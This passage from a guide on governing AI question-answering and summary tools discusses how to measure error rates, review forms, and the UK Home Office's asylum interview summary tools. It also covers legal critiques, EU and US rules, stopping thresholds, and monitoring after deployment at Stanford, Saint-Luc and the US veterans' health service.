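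The agency can measure its own catch rate by copying Biro's method. Staff plant 30 errors, for example, among the answers awaiting review and remove any that slip through before anyone uses them. If reviewers catch ten, the catch rate is about a third, though with only 30 errors it could plausibly be from 19% to 51%. Staff can also use the catch rate to correct an estimate of the error rate. If reviewers find eight wrong answers in a random sample of 500, the error rate appears to be 1.6%, but with a catch rate of a third, the sample probably contained about 24 wrong answers, or close to 5%.

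### A usable review form

Reviewers need a written definition of an error, because what they count as one can depend heavily on their instructions. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of 565 notes written by three commercial AI products, used AI models to judge whether possible errors were real. With the same evidence and settings, the models confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under one instruction and 79.0% under another. People probably vary less, but if a form has only the question "Is this answer accurate?", each reviewer has to choose a standard.

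A written scale also helps with grading harm. In a study by Fox and colleagues, a physician on the team and an independent clinician graded different sets of findings on the same scale. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

Here is how a reviewer might fill in a form for an answer about the east clinic. The answer was "Night deliveries stopped in March. The only reason was a generator failure."

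| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and system version | Why did the east clinic stop night deliveries? Version 3 |
| Intended reader | Programme officer |
| Facts the answer needs (fill in before reading it) | Generator failure; staff afraid to travel at night |
| Claim 1, verdict and source | Stopped in March. Supported by the June evaluation |
| Claim 2, verdict and source | Generator was the only reason. Contradicted by an interview |
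| Needed facts left out | Staff afraid to travel at night |
| Details this reader shouldn't receive | None |
| Harm if nobody corrects it | Serious: the agency may buy a generator and leave staff in danger |
| Decision | Correct, then release |
| Reviewer, time spent and sources opened | Reviewer 2, 11 minutes, three documents |

The reviewer lists the needed facts first because it is hard to notice what is missing from a fluent answer. Fox and colleagues found the same difficulty in AI reviewers, which performed close to chance when they simply looked for omissions. The AI reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the source and then checked the note for each one, but the better of two versions still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues did not test the method on people, but it takes little effort to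 try.

Checkers should mark each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not found", and have a separate field for the exact passage from the source. Asking for the passage makes it harder to approve a citation just because it is on the right subject. Recording the time and which sources the checker opened lets a manager notice when someone has approved 40 answers in ten minutes.

The reviewer of this answer must have permission to read the transcripts, or they will miss the interview and approve the answer. The completed review form is also a sensitive record, so the reviewer should cite the interview by number and not mention that the speaker was a midwife.

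## Approving use in decisions about people

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two AI tools when deciding asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other answers questions about the ministry's notes on conditions in the countries that applicants have fled. The ministry piloted both tools with some care, but it now uses the summaries differently from how it tested them.

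### The 2024 pilots

Officials who decide asylum claims spend a lot of time reading interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares decision-makers who had one of two AI tools with colleagues who had neither. Both groups logged their own cases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
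| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy | Specialists read every summary and removed 9% | 5% of survey respondents lacked confidence in it |

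The 23-minute saving was 32%, so the comparison group must have spent about 72 minutes reviewing each transcript. Users said the summary refreshed their memory and showed them what the claim was about. The designers left source references out of the summary to keep the pilot simple, and some users said this limited the time they saved. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that opposes the tools, attributes the missing references to the policy tool, apparently by mistake. Users of the policy tool reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

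According to the evaluation, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Ministers and campaigners both quote this figure, but it represents six of the 26 people who replied to a survey. The 5% for the policy tool represents two people out of 39. It also measures how users felt about the answers, whereas specialists checked the summaries directly.

### Did the tools affect decisions?

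The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions. Its assessors had marked a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar proportion of each sample met its standard.

This finding is weak evidence about ordinary use of the summaries, because specialists had already removed the faulty ones and officials decided those cases in the usual way. Keeping the specialist check in a full rollout would probably take more time than the tool saves, since a specialist is likely to need more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript.

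The samples were also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, from the Asylum Information Database (unrelated to UNDP's chatbot), reports that only 52% of decisions met the Home Office's own standards in 2024. The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions that assessors marked. Even if they had marked every logged case in the summary pilot, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been

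1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. With 50 decisions from each group, it would have been about 20 points.

The true effect could easily be smaller than that and still matter. Suppose 9% of summaries are faulty and a quarter of those spoil a decision that would otherwise have met the standard. The share of good decisions would fall by about two percentage points, which would affect hundreds of people across tens of thousands of claims. A study would need nearly 10,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

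The pilots have other weaknesses, most of which the Home Office acknowledges. It chose the units because they were available, so they may not be typical. The comparison group in each phase of the summary pilot had only 15 people, so a few slow readers could have inflated the time saving. For the summary tool, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test other groups properly.

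The evidence on over-reliance comes from interviews in which users said the summaries had not influenced their decisions and could not have. But learning from a summary what a claim is about may affect what an official looks for in the transcript, and people may not notice automation bias in themselves.

Ordinary decisions are often poor, which complicates the comparison. AIDA also cites the National Audit Office, which found significant or fail errors in 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025. A tool that makes some errors could still improve on that, for example by pointing a tired official to a passage they had missed. The pilots were too small to detect a modest improvement either.

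To justify a rollout without the full check, the Home Office would have needed to know how often unfiltered summaries are wrong and what officials do with the wrong ones. Specialists could estimate the error rate by comparing a random sample of summaries with the full transcripts and counting both missing and false facts. To see how officials handle errors, the Home Office could run a test on closed cases, so that no applicant is at risk. Some officials would get a sound summary and others a summary with a known error. All of them could open the transcript, and the software could record whether they did. About 100 decisions in each group would probably be enough to detect a drop in the share of good decisions from 52% to 32%.

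### From pilot to rollout

The 2025 evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards. All asylum decision-makers got the policy tool in July 2025. On 10 April 2026, a member of Parliament asked about error rates. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, replied on 20 April with figures from the 2024 pilots (*Asylum*). In a second answer, also titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) confirmed that the summary tool went live on 27 April.

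*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the first results from live use, obtained through freedom of information requests. Specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. The other 19 are unexplained, and if they all failed too, the rate would be 32%. Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review, where 30 out of 56 failed. If only those 30 are counted as failures, the rate across all 203 summaries is 15%.

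All of these rates are above the pilot's 9%, and Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, concludes that the error rate has risen. It may have, but the standard for failing a summary has also changed. In the pilot, specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or missing information. Under the current marking form, a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone can't fail a summary. The new standard could therefore pass summaries with omissions that specialists would have removed in the pilot, and fail accurate summaries that specialists find unhelpful.

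Open Rights Group also reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Illingworth explains that this share is an estimate, based on an average of 17,515 cases a month. Four months at that rate would be about 70,000 cases, but the tool was live for only a little over three months, and some cases may not have had a summary. If specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the failure rate is accurate to within about six percentage points either way, whether the total was 20,000 or 70,000. The share therefore matters less than the failures outside the sample, which went to decision-makers without a specialist's check. At a 22% failure rate, every 20,000 summaries would include 4,400 failures.

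Officials can report a bad summary to an inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months. Specialists found 45 failures among 203 summaries, which suggests that officials either don't notice most faults or don't report them.

Open Rights Group says both tools use GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might make fewer errors, but the Home Office would have to test it before relying on it.

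### The government's case

Ministers describe the tools as aids. According to Norris, officials must read all the evidence in a case before they decide it, and routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document the applicant submitted. Users of the policy tool must open the full country note. Specialists continue to test that tool with the ministry's country information team, and Norris wrote in April that similar arrangements for the summary tool were under way. A Cabinet Office taskforce reviewed and agreed the methods for evaluating the pilots.

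The ministry has kept to this position. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said in October that trained caseworkers make the decisions and can't use the tools in isolation. The spokesperson also said the ministry regularly monitors performance and will publish updated evaluations.

On this view, a summary is like a colleague's briefing note. It helps an official find what they need in a long file, and the applicant loses nothing because the official still reads the applicant's own words.

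Illingworth objects that officials saved the 23 minutes by spending less time on the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This goes too far, since people read faster when they already know what a document is about. But some officials may be skipping pages, and a record of which pages they opened would help to show whether they are. The Home Office's quality check covers whether officials considered the documents, but it doesn't compare the summary with the transcript.

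### The critics' legal case

The fullest legal argument against the tools is Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion the group commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They accept that faster and cheaper decisions are a good aim. Their objection starts from the fact that both tools write new text. Unlike an index, which leaves the transcript as it is, a summary can omit a fact that a claim depends on. An official who relies on that summary may overlook relevant evidence or make a factual mistake, and either can make the decision unlawful.

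English law also requires public bodies to make reasonable enquiries before they act, which lawyers call the Tameside duty. The barristers argue that this duty is heightened here, and that the Home Office has to investigate how accurate the tools are, how they affect decisions, whether they discriminate, and whether something other than AI could save the same time. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, requires a rigorous assessment of the danger an applicant would face if returned. The barristers doubt that a process is rigorous enough if it exposes officials to inaccurate summaries without proper safeguards.

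The barristers argue that procedural fairness gives applicants a right to know whether and how AI is involved in their case, and to receive the summary. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes their reasoning that this applies most strongly to interview summaries, since the applicant supplied the information and is well placed to correct it. The interviews cover matters such as religion, politics and sexual orientation, and the barristers also consider it a breach of data protection law if the tool misstates personal data, or if applicants get no explanation of the tool or no chance to correct its output.

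Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect groups protected by equality law. The Home Office says it completed equality assessments for both tools and that these show compliance. The barristers say they can't be satisfied that it has met the duty, because it hasn't published the assessments.

Much of the opinion is conditional, because the barristers had only public information about how officials use the tools. If officials read every transcript in full, most of the argument about overlooked evidence fails. The argument about telling applicants is stronger because the facts aren't in dispute. Illingworth reports that Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August that the ministry doesn't specifically tell applicants about the AI. A court might still decide that fairness doesn't require disclosing an internal aid, just as it doesn't require disclosing an official's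 own notes.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office has also said it did not follow the government's AI Playbook, which sets standards for departments. The Home Office referred to the pilots in its explanation. The Playbook came out in February 2025, after the pilots but before either tool went to all staff.

### Courts and regulators

No court appears to have ruled on whether either tool is lawful. The nearest case is an appeal by a Moroccan woman and her child, described in The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use After Fake Evidence Cited*. The Home Office had refused her claim, citing a July 2021 country note that supposedly found Morocco offered women in her position enough protection. An Upper Tribunal judge concluded that the note seemed never to have existed and that the references to it looked like the work of AI.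 The Home Office later produced an unpublished internal note, which made no general finding that such women were safe and included concerns about child marriage and marital rape. The appeal was continuing when The Law Platform published its report.

The judge raised the possibility that someone had used AI but didn't establish it. The report doesn't connect the refusal to the policy tool. An official could have used a consumer chatbot, or cited the internal note under the wrong name and misread it. Whatever the cause, an official who opened the cited note before signing the refusal would have found the problem. Software could enforce this check by rejecting any citation to a note that isn't in the ministry's library.

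Outsiders can't easily check the evidence behind the approval. On 8 June 2026, the Information Commissioner decided that the Home Office could withhold information someone had requested about the evaluation of the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The decision concerned freedom of information law, so it doesn't settle whether the tools comply with data protection law.

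The borders inspectorate may look into the tools next. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it plans next year's inspections, though it won't confirm its topics in advance. In 2025, the inspectorate found that one of the tools varied in effectiveness and reliability.

### How much influence an answer may have

Before approving a system, an organisation needs to decide what its answers may influence. The invented aid agency might reasonably let its programme officer use an answer about the east clinic to plan a visit. That approval shouldn't extend to deciding which families get shelter, because a document the system missed could leave a family without it.

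The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It doesn't bind the Home Office, but it covers asylum offices in EU countries. AI that public authorities use to help examine asylum claims is high-risk under the Act, as are systems that assess eligibility for public health care or sort emergency patients by urgency. Many AI medical devices are high-risk too. A system on the Act's list of sensitive uses can escape the high-risk class if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. The supplier of an interview summary tool might claim this exception, but its success should depend on how officials actually use the summaries. A hospital tool that only finds a laboratory result is probably not high-risk, but one that recommends treatment may count as a medical device.

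The Act requires risk management, accuracy testing, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems. Public bodies must assess how a system on the list would affect fundamental rights before using it. They must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, and those people can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. EU lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for asylum and the other listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. Johari (2026) points out that the delay doesn't suspend the procedural duties that follow from non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to persecution or torture. An asylum office that uses AI to assemble the facts of a case still has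 to meet those duties.

An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office (M-25-21) defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to important services. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. A 2024 memo also required agencies to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, but the 2025 memo dropped this as a separate requirement.

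Under both sets of rules, an organisation can avoid the strictest duties by describing a tool as a mere aid. The organisation should have to show that this description is accurate. For example, the software could require officials to cite a page of the transcript, rather than the summary, for each reason they give for refusing a claim. This would make it harder to decide a claim from the summary alone, though an official could still miss a passage that the summary left out.

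### Telling people and letting them correct the output

UK asylum applicants can already correct the record of their interview. The Home Office could send the summary with that record, explain in a sentence or two that AI wrote the summary, and ask whether anything important is missing. This is a good way to catch omissions, because applicants know what they said and don't have to search 50 pages to find what was left out.

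If applicants were asked to check the summary, many would need a translation, some would need a lawyer's help, and officials would have to spend time on each correction. Applicants might also check the summary and neglect the full record, which matters more. The Home Office could limit the delay by setting a short deadline, as long as it didn't treat a missed deadline as agreement that the summary was right.

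An aid agency's answer about one family may draw on interviews with its neighbours, which the agency shouldn't show the family. It can instead show the family the statements about them that it plans to rely on, reading these aloud if necessary, and let them respond before it decides.

Telling applicants about the summaries also makes the agency's complaint records more useful. Few applicants can challenge a summary they don't know exists, so without that notice, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that the system works well.

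### Setting the stopping rule in advance

The Home Office hasn't published an error rate at which it would stop using the summaries. It went ahead after specialists removed 9% of them in the pilot, and it has continued using them after 22% of those checked failed. Either decision might be defensible, but without a limit set beforehand, almost any result can seem good enough to justify continuing.

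Suppose an asylum office decides that at most 5% of summaries may contain a serious error, meaning a missing or altered fact that could change the decision. Specialists then check 300 randomly chosen summaries against the full transcripts. If the true rate were 5%, they would find 15 summaries with serious errors on average, and the chance of finding eight or fewer would be about 3%. The office can therefore approve wider use if they find eight or fewer, and otherwise keep the full check in place while it fixes the tool. A tool with a true rate of 2% would pass this test about 85% of the time.

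Even a 5% limit would allow up to 1,000 serious errors in 20,000 summaries. An office that considers this too many can set the limit at 1%, but the same 300 summaries would then have to contain no serious errors.

Some events should stop the project regardless of its average performance, such as an answer that cites a nonexistent country note or evidence that officials regularly decide claims without opening the transcript. The person with the authority to stop the project should not be responsible for meeting the savings target, because that would give them a reason to wait for better figures.

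The office also has to decide what happens to cases already in progress. Officials can return to reading the transcript without a summary, as they did in the pilot when specialists removed one. If an official refused an applicant after reading a faulty summary, the office would have to compare the decision with the transcript and reopen the case if the fault could have affected the outcome. It can do this only if it has kept the summary the official saw.

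## Tracking errors after launch

After launch, users can ask questions that nobody thought to include in the test set. The records, the model and the way people use the system also change. An organisation therefore has to keep counting errors for as long as the system runs, or it won't know when the error rate has passed the limit it set.

### What tests before launch leave out

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, logged predictions for 212 admissions to an intensive care unit in Bern. The predictions came from an alarm for organ failure, not a language model. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last blood test was under two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order more tests when they are worried, so it predicted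 a lower risk for patients without recent tests.

The alarm's developers had looked for this problem before launch and found only a minor effect, but they had excluded the moments when key measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst. Doctors at the bedside couldn't see it either. The problem was discovered only because someone had logged the predictions and compared them with what happened to the patients.

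### ChatEHR at Stanford

Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe the most detailed published attempt to track errors in a chat system for patient records. Stanford opened the system, ChatEHR, to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and similar staff on 9 September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 people became routine users after completing a training video that stressed checking the output.

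The paper reports 23,000 sessions for this period, but it also reports 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 responses, so the 23,000 is probably a count of responses.

ChatEHR places the patient's chart in the model's prompt instead of searching for passages. If the chart is too long, software splits it, sends the parts to the model in parallel and combines the results. Users first choose a date range and the types of data to include, so the prompt often contains less than the whole chart. Only about a third of sessions used every type of data.

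Stanford chose its models partly using a benchmark of 121 medical tasks. After launch, software grouped users' questions into 849 kinds of task, and only ten of the 20 most common matched a task in the benchmark. The grouping is rough, since clinicians agreed with the software's label about 74% of the time, but the benchmark had evidently missed much of what users asked.

The team therefore checked claims in real conversations, using a method adapted from VeriFact. Software cut each summary into pieces of about 500 characters and found up to 200 similar passages in the chart for each piece. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the passages supported the piece and sorted any unsupported claims into hallucinations and contradictions (which the paper calls inaccuracies).

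| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations examined | 1,137 | 1,649 (a 10% sample) |
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Contradictions per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

After launch, summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each. Since half the summaries had one or none, the other half must have averaged about four.

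The paper doesn't report how many claims a summary contained, so these figures don't give the share of claims that were unsupported. That share would be about 12% if a typical summary made 20 claims and about 3% if it made 80.

It is also unclear how much harm the errors could do. The team instructed the judge to grade each summary on a five-level scale from no harm to death, but the paper doesn't report the grades. A manual review of the pilot found mostly events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and wrongly inferred care plans. A confused number could be trivial or lead to the wrong dose. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that a ten-week pilot of a different Stanford summary tool, with 11 physicians, found low potential for harm. That result may not apply to ChatEHR, where users can ask for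 any kind of summary.

The judge makes errors too, and Shah and colleagues don't report how often clinicians agreed with it on these summaries. Like VeriFact's judge, it can miss a supporting passage and doesn't check for omissions. The team checked only responses to requests for a summary, which made up 30% of the sample. Direct questions were more common, at 42% of all queries, but they report no comparable error rate for the answers.

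The figures are more useful for comparisons over time. If the team keeps the method fixed and the average jumps from 2.3 to 4 unsupported claims per summary, something has probably gone wrong. The team also has to sample, because ChatEHR writes too many summaries to review them all. At the sampled rate, it wrote about 7,100 in those twelve weeks, with more than 16,000 unsupported claims by the judge's count. By July 2026 it had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

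Stanford estimates that the chat window saves about $2.2 million a year. The estimate assumes that every query saves ten minutes, which the team didn't measure, and it doesn't subtract the cost of errors.

### Retesting fixed tasks when the model changes

ChatEHR also runs seven fixed tasks, such as identifying hospital patients who might benefit from hospice care. These are easier to monitor because the instructions and the type of data stay the same. For each new task, the team builds a test set that contains patients, the parts of their records to use, the prompt and the correct results as judged by clinicians.

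Whenever a company updates or retires a model, the team reruns the test set for each task that uses it. The new scores help the team decide whether to keep or replace the model. The team also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' records and compares them with the originals. This can reveal a broken data feed or a change in how staff write notes, which testing on stored copies would not reveal.

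Clinicians also say whether they agree with the results they see. For example, they agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they rated. But these ratings cover only patients the software flagged. Patients it missed can be found only in the test set or through a separate check of unflagged patients.

An organisation can do something similar for a chat system by picking common questions from its log and rerunning them after every change. It should add new questions regularly, because what people ask will change over time. It should also ask its provider for a fixed model version, since it can't retest after a change it doesn't know about.

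### Why few complaints do not mean few errors

Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs a chatbot inside its record software that answers questions using patients' notes, hospital guidance and medical literature. In a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, users rated 47 of its 815 answers, or 5.8% (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*).

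The hospital then opened the chatbot to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over about five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations but left only 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of the answers. At the pilot's rate, they would have left more than 1,100. Of the 190 ratings, 90 were positive and 100 negative, about the same balance as in the pilot, so users don't seem to have rated less often because they were happier with the answers.

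Griot and colleagues suggest several reasons. Clinicians are busy, nothing obliges them to rate an answer, and each extra click puts some people off. The pilot's volunteers were also probably keener, and they knew they were being studied.

Ratings can mislead too. One pilot user gave a thumbs-up to an answer and then commented that it had misreported an eye operation.

Users miss many errors and, for all these reasons, report few of the ones they notice. Suppose a system gives 20,000 answers a month and 5% are wrong. If users notice a third of the 1,000 errors and report one in 50 of those, the organisation receives about seven reports. If the error rate doubles, it receives about 13, and could easily mistake the increase for the effect of an ordinary busy month.

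The measured rejection rate also depends on which users rate answers. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a chat system in an academic medical centre's record software, where users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Residents used it often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it more. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. The combined rejection rate was 20%, but it would have been 46% if the two groups had rated equal numbers of answers, with no change in the system.

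Complaints are still worth collecting because they sometimes reveal a fault nobody was looking for, but their number can't serve as an error rate. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that user complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough on their own.

### The US veterans' health service

The weakest position is to have no way of connecting harm to the tool. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General published its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* on 11 June 2026. The review covers the department's health service. The department lets staff use patient information with two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians paste in the information and write their own instructions.

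The inspectors couldn't find out how widely staff used the tools for clinical work, because the department had no way to measure it. They found an internal app where staff had shared 135 prompts. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising. The department supplied tips on writing prompts but didn't select or test the shared ones.

The department had labelled a separate tool that drafts notes from recorded visits as high-impact, so the White House's 2025 memo required testing and monitoring for it. It hadn't given the chat tools that label, though staff used them for much the same purpose. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that can go into a patient's record.

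Notes written with the chat tools carried no label, so nobody could go back and find them. The system for reporting patient harm and near misses had no category for AI either. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it. This is very weak evidence of safety. A report about a wrong dose might describe only what happened to the patient, perhaps because the person filing it didn't know that a chatbot had written the note.

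The inspectors made three recommendations:

- Define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
- Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools should also apply to the chat tools.
- Build AI monitoring into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report problems.

The health service agreed with the last two and, in principle, with the first. Its target for all three is April 2027. It had already begun to act after the inspectors' warning in January. Its patient safety centre now has a seat on an AI committee, and it plans to add an AI category to the reporting system.

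The category will help only if the person filing a report knows that AI was involved, so the notes also need labels showing when AI was used. The planned guidance also includes penalties for inappropriate use, which may be reasonable but could discourage a nurse from reporting an error in a note she wasn't supposed to write with a chatbot. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting, which would reduce that problem.

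### What to log, and for how long

Noori and colleagues propose a standard log entry with nine fields: details of the event, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the input, the intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and any feedback. For a system that searches, the intermediate steps include the passages it retrieved. They recommend a compact entry for every use and a fuller one for some uses, such as a random sample, risky cases and those in the period after a major update.

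A hospital or agency could start with the following periods and adjust them to its own legal duties and deadlines for appeals.

| What to keep | What it is for | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of questions and answers | Reconstructing a bad answer | 90 days, or until a review ends |
| Time, user's role, versions of the model and prompt, and identifiers of the passages | Finding other answers with the same fault | Two years |
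| Any answer used in a decision about a person, with its sources | Reopening the decision | As long as the person can challenge it |
| Findings from reviews, without names | Seeing which faults recur | Two years |

The identifiers are useful only if the organisation keeps old versions of each document. If someone corrects the June evaluation and the system overwrites the original, a reviewer can no longer tell what text the model used.

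These logs conflict with the privacy advice to store as little as possible, and the patient chatbot that left its conversations open to the public shows what a log can expose. One option is to keep a log but limit what anyone reads in it. To protect patients' anonymity at Saint-Luc, Griot and colleagues classified the pilot's conversations from the opening message and an automatic title, without reading the answers. They could therefore tell what people asked for, but not how often the answers were wrong. They now suggest reviewing samples of conversations or having a second model check for unsafe answers.

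Logging references to passages instead of their text reduces the conflict between privacy and error review but doesn't remove it. If someone steals the log, a passage number exposes less than a copy of a midwife's transcript. But the user's question may name her, and a reviewer can't judge an answer without reading it. Stanford HAI reports that researchers there analyse anonymised logs, which helps, though a log without names can still contain enough detail to identify someone.

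Keeping all the text for a short time and a small sample for longer seems the best compromise. Suppose an agency deletes the full text after 90 days except for a random 5%. If a serious error emerges after six months, there is a 95% chance that the text has been deleted, unless the answer fed into a decision and was saved in the case file. Most agencies should accept that loss for routine questions. Few people should have access to the log, and users' managers should not be among them. If staff think their boss reads every question, some will go back to consumer chatbots, which the agency can't monitor.

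### Choosing which answers to review

A reviewer should draw one sample at random from all the answers, whether or not anyone rated them, and a second from those where an error would do the most harm. Suppose the agency's system gives 4,000 answers a month, of which 400 concern medicines, violence or who qualifies for aid. Reviewers read 60 of these and find six errors, then read 60 of the other 3,600 and find three. The estimated number of errors is

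400 × 6/60 + 3,600 × 3/60 = 40 + 180 = 220,

or 5.5% of the answers. Simply dividing nine errors by 120 answers would give 7.5%, which is too high because the risky answers make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total.

Software can help pick risky answers for review. Unell and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which answers users would reject, based on the question, the user's job and department, and which language model answered. Given one rejected answer and one accepted one, it ranked the rejected answer as riskier about 72% of the time. At one setting it flagged 263 of 427 rated answers and caught 138 of the 168 rejections. That is too imprecise for blocking answers but good enough for weighting a review sample toward risky ones. Because the model predicts dissatisfaction, it will tend to miss fluent errors that users like.

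Teams can also look for possible errors with little effort by checking whether the system's answers to the same question differ. Noori and colleagues recorded the answers of a language model in San Diego that was asked the same questions about sepsis patients several times. Its answers about where a patient went after discharge were very consistent. But when asked whether a note meant that the patient had already left the hospital, it gave differing answers at least once for 36.6% of patients. Questions with such inconsistent answers deserve more human review.

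*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends reviews on a fixed schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and extra ones after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update.

### Tracing an error to its cause

A wrong answer can come from the search, the model or the record, and each needs a different fix. A reviewer can usually use the log to find the cause by checking which documents exist and which passages reached the model.

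| What the reviewer finds | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A document has the answer, but the model never received it | Retrieval | Fix the index, the search or the permissions |
| The model received the right passage but misstated or ignored it | Generation | Change the instructions or the model |
| No document has the answer, but the system gave one anyway | Generation | Change the instructions or the model so that it declines |
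| The answer matches its source, but the source is wrong or out of date | Record | Correct the document and index it again |

To confirm the cause, the reviewer can give the model the right passage by hand and ask the question several times. If the answers are now correct, the search probably caused the error. In a system like ChatEHR, which doesn't search, the reviewer can instead check whether the user's chosen dates and data types left out the relevant note.

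A user's description of a fault may point to the wrong cause. One physician at Saint-Luc complained of an omission and asked whether the chatbot could read pathology reports. The hospital hadn't indexed those results correctly, so a better model wouldn't have helped. Another user reported a hallucination because the chatbot wrote that doctors were considering palliative care. The notes didn't mention this, though the user said it was true. The chatbot's claim was still unsupported, but the record was also incomplete.

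Errors in the record can come from other AI tools. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. The decision was to stop the drug, but the AI tool that drafted the note wrote "Continue tacrolimus." A question-answering system could repeat that instruction and cite the note correctly. Someone has to correct the note and any later notes that repeat the error.

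Once an error has been fixed, the reviewer should add the question that exposed it to the test set and measure whether that type of error has become less common. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a team that sorted 107 pieces of user feedback by theme, made changes and compared failure rates before and after. An organisation with several AI tools should also check the others for the same weakness. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring by capability, such as summarising, because a flaw in one capability may affect every tool that uses it.

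### When to suspend, and what to correct

Some events justify switching the system off at once, such as the disclosure of a restricted record to someone without permission to see it, or a seriously harmful error whose cause nobody has found. A narrower step is often enough, such as returning to the previous model, removing one document or blocking questions about medicines.

A rise in ordinary errors is harder to judge because the counts vary by chance. Suppose reviewers read 200 random answers a month and normally find ten errors. They would find 17 or more by chance in only about 2% of months, so 17 is a sensible trigger for an investigation. If the true error rate doubled to 10%, they would reach that threshold in the first month about 80% of the time.

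Once staff know the cause of an error, they have to find the other answers it affected. They can search the log for the identifier of a faulty document or the version of a faulty model. Retrieval failures are harder to trace because the missing passage never appeared in the log. After the repair, staff can rerun old questions and compare the new answers with the original ones, but only if they kept the text of the questions.

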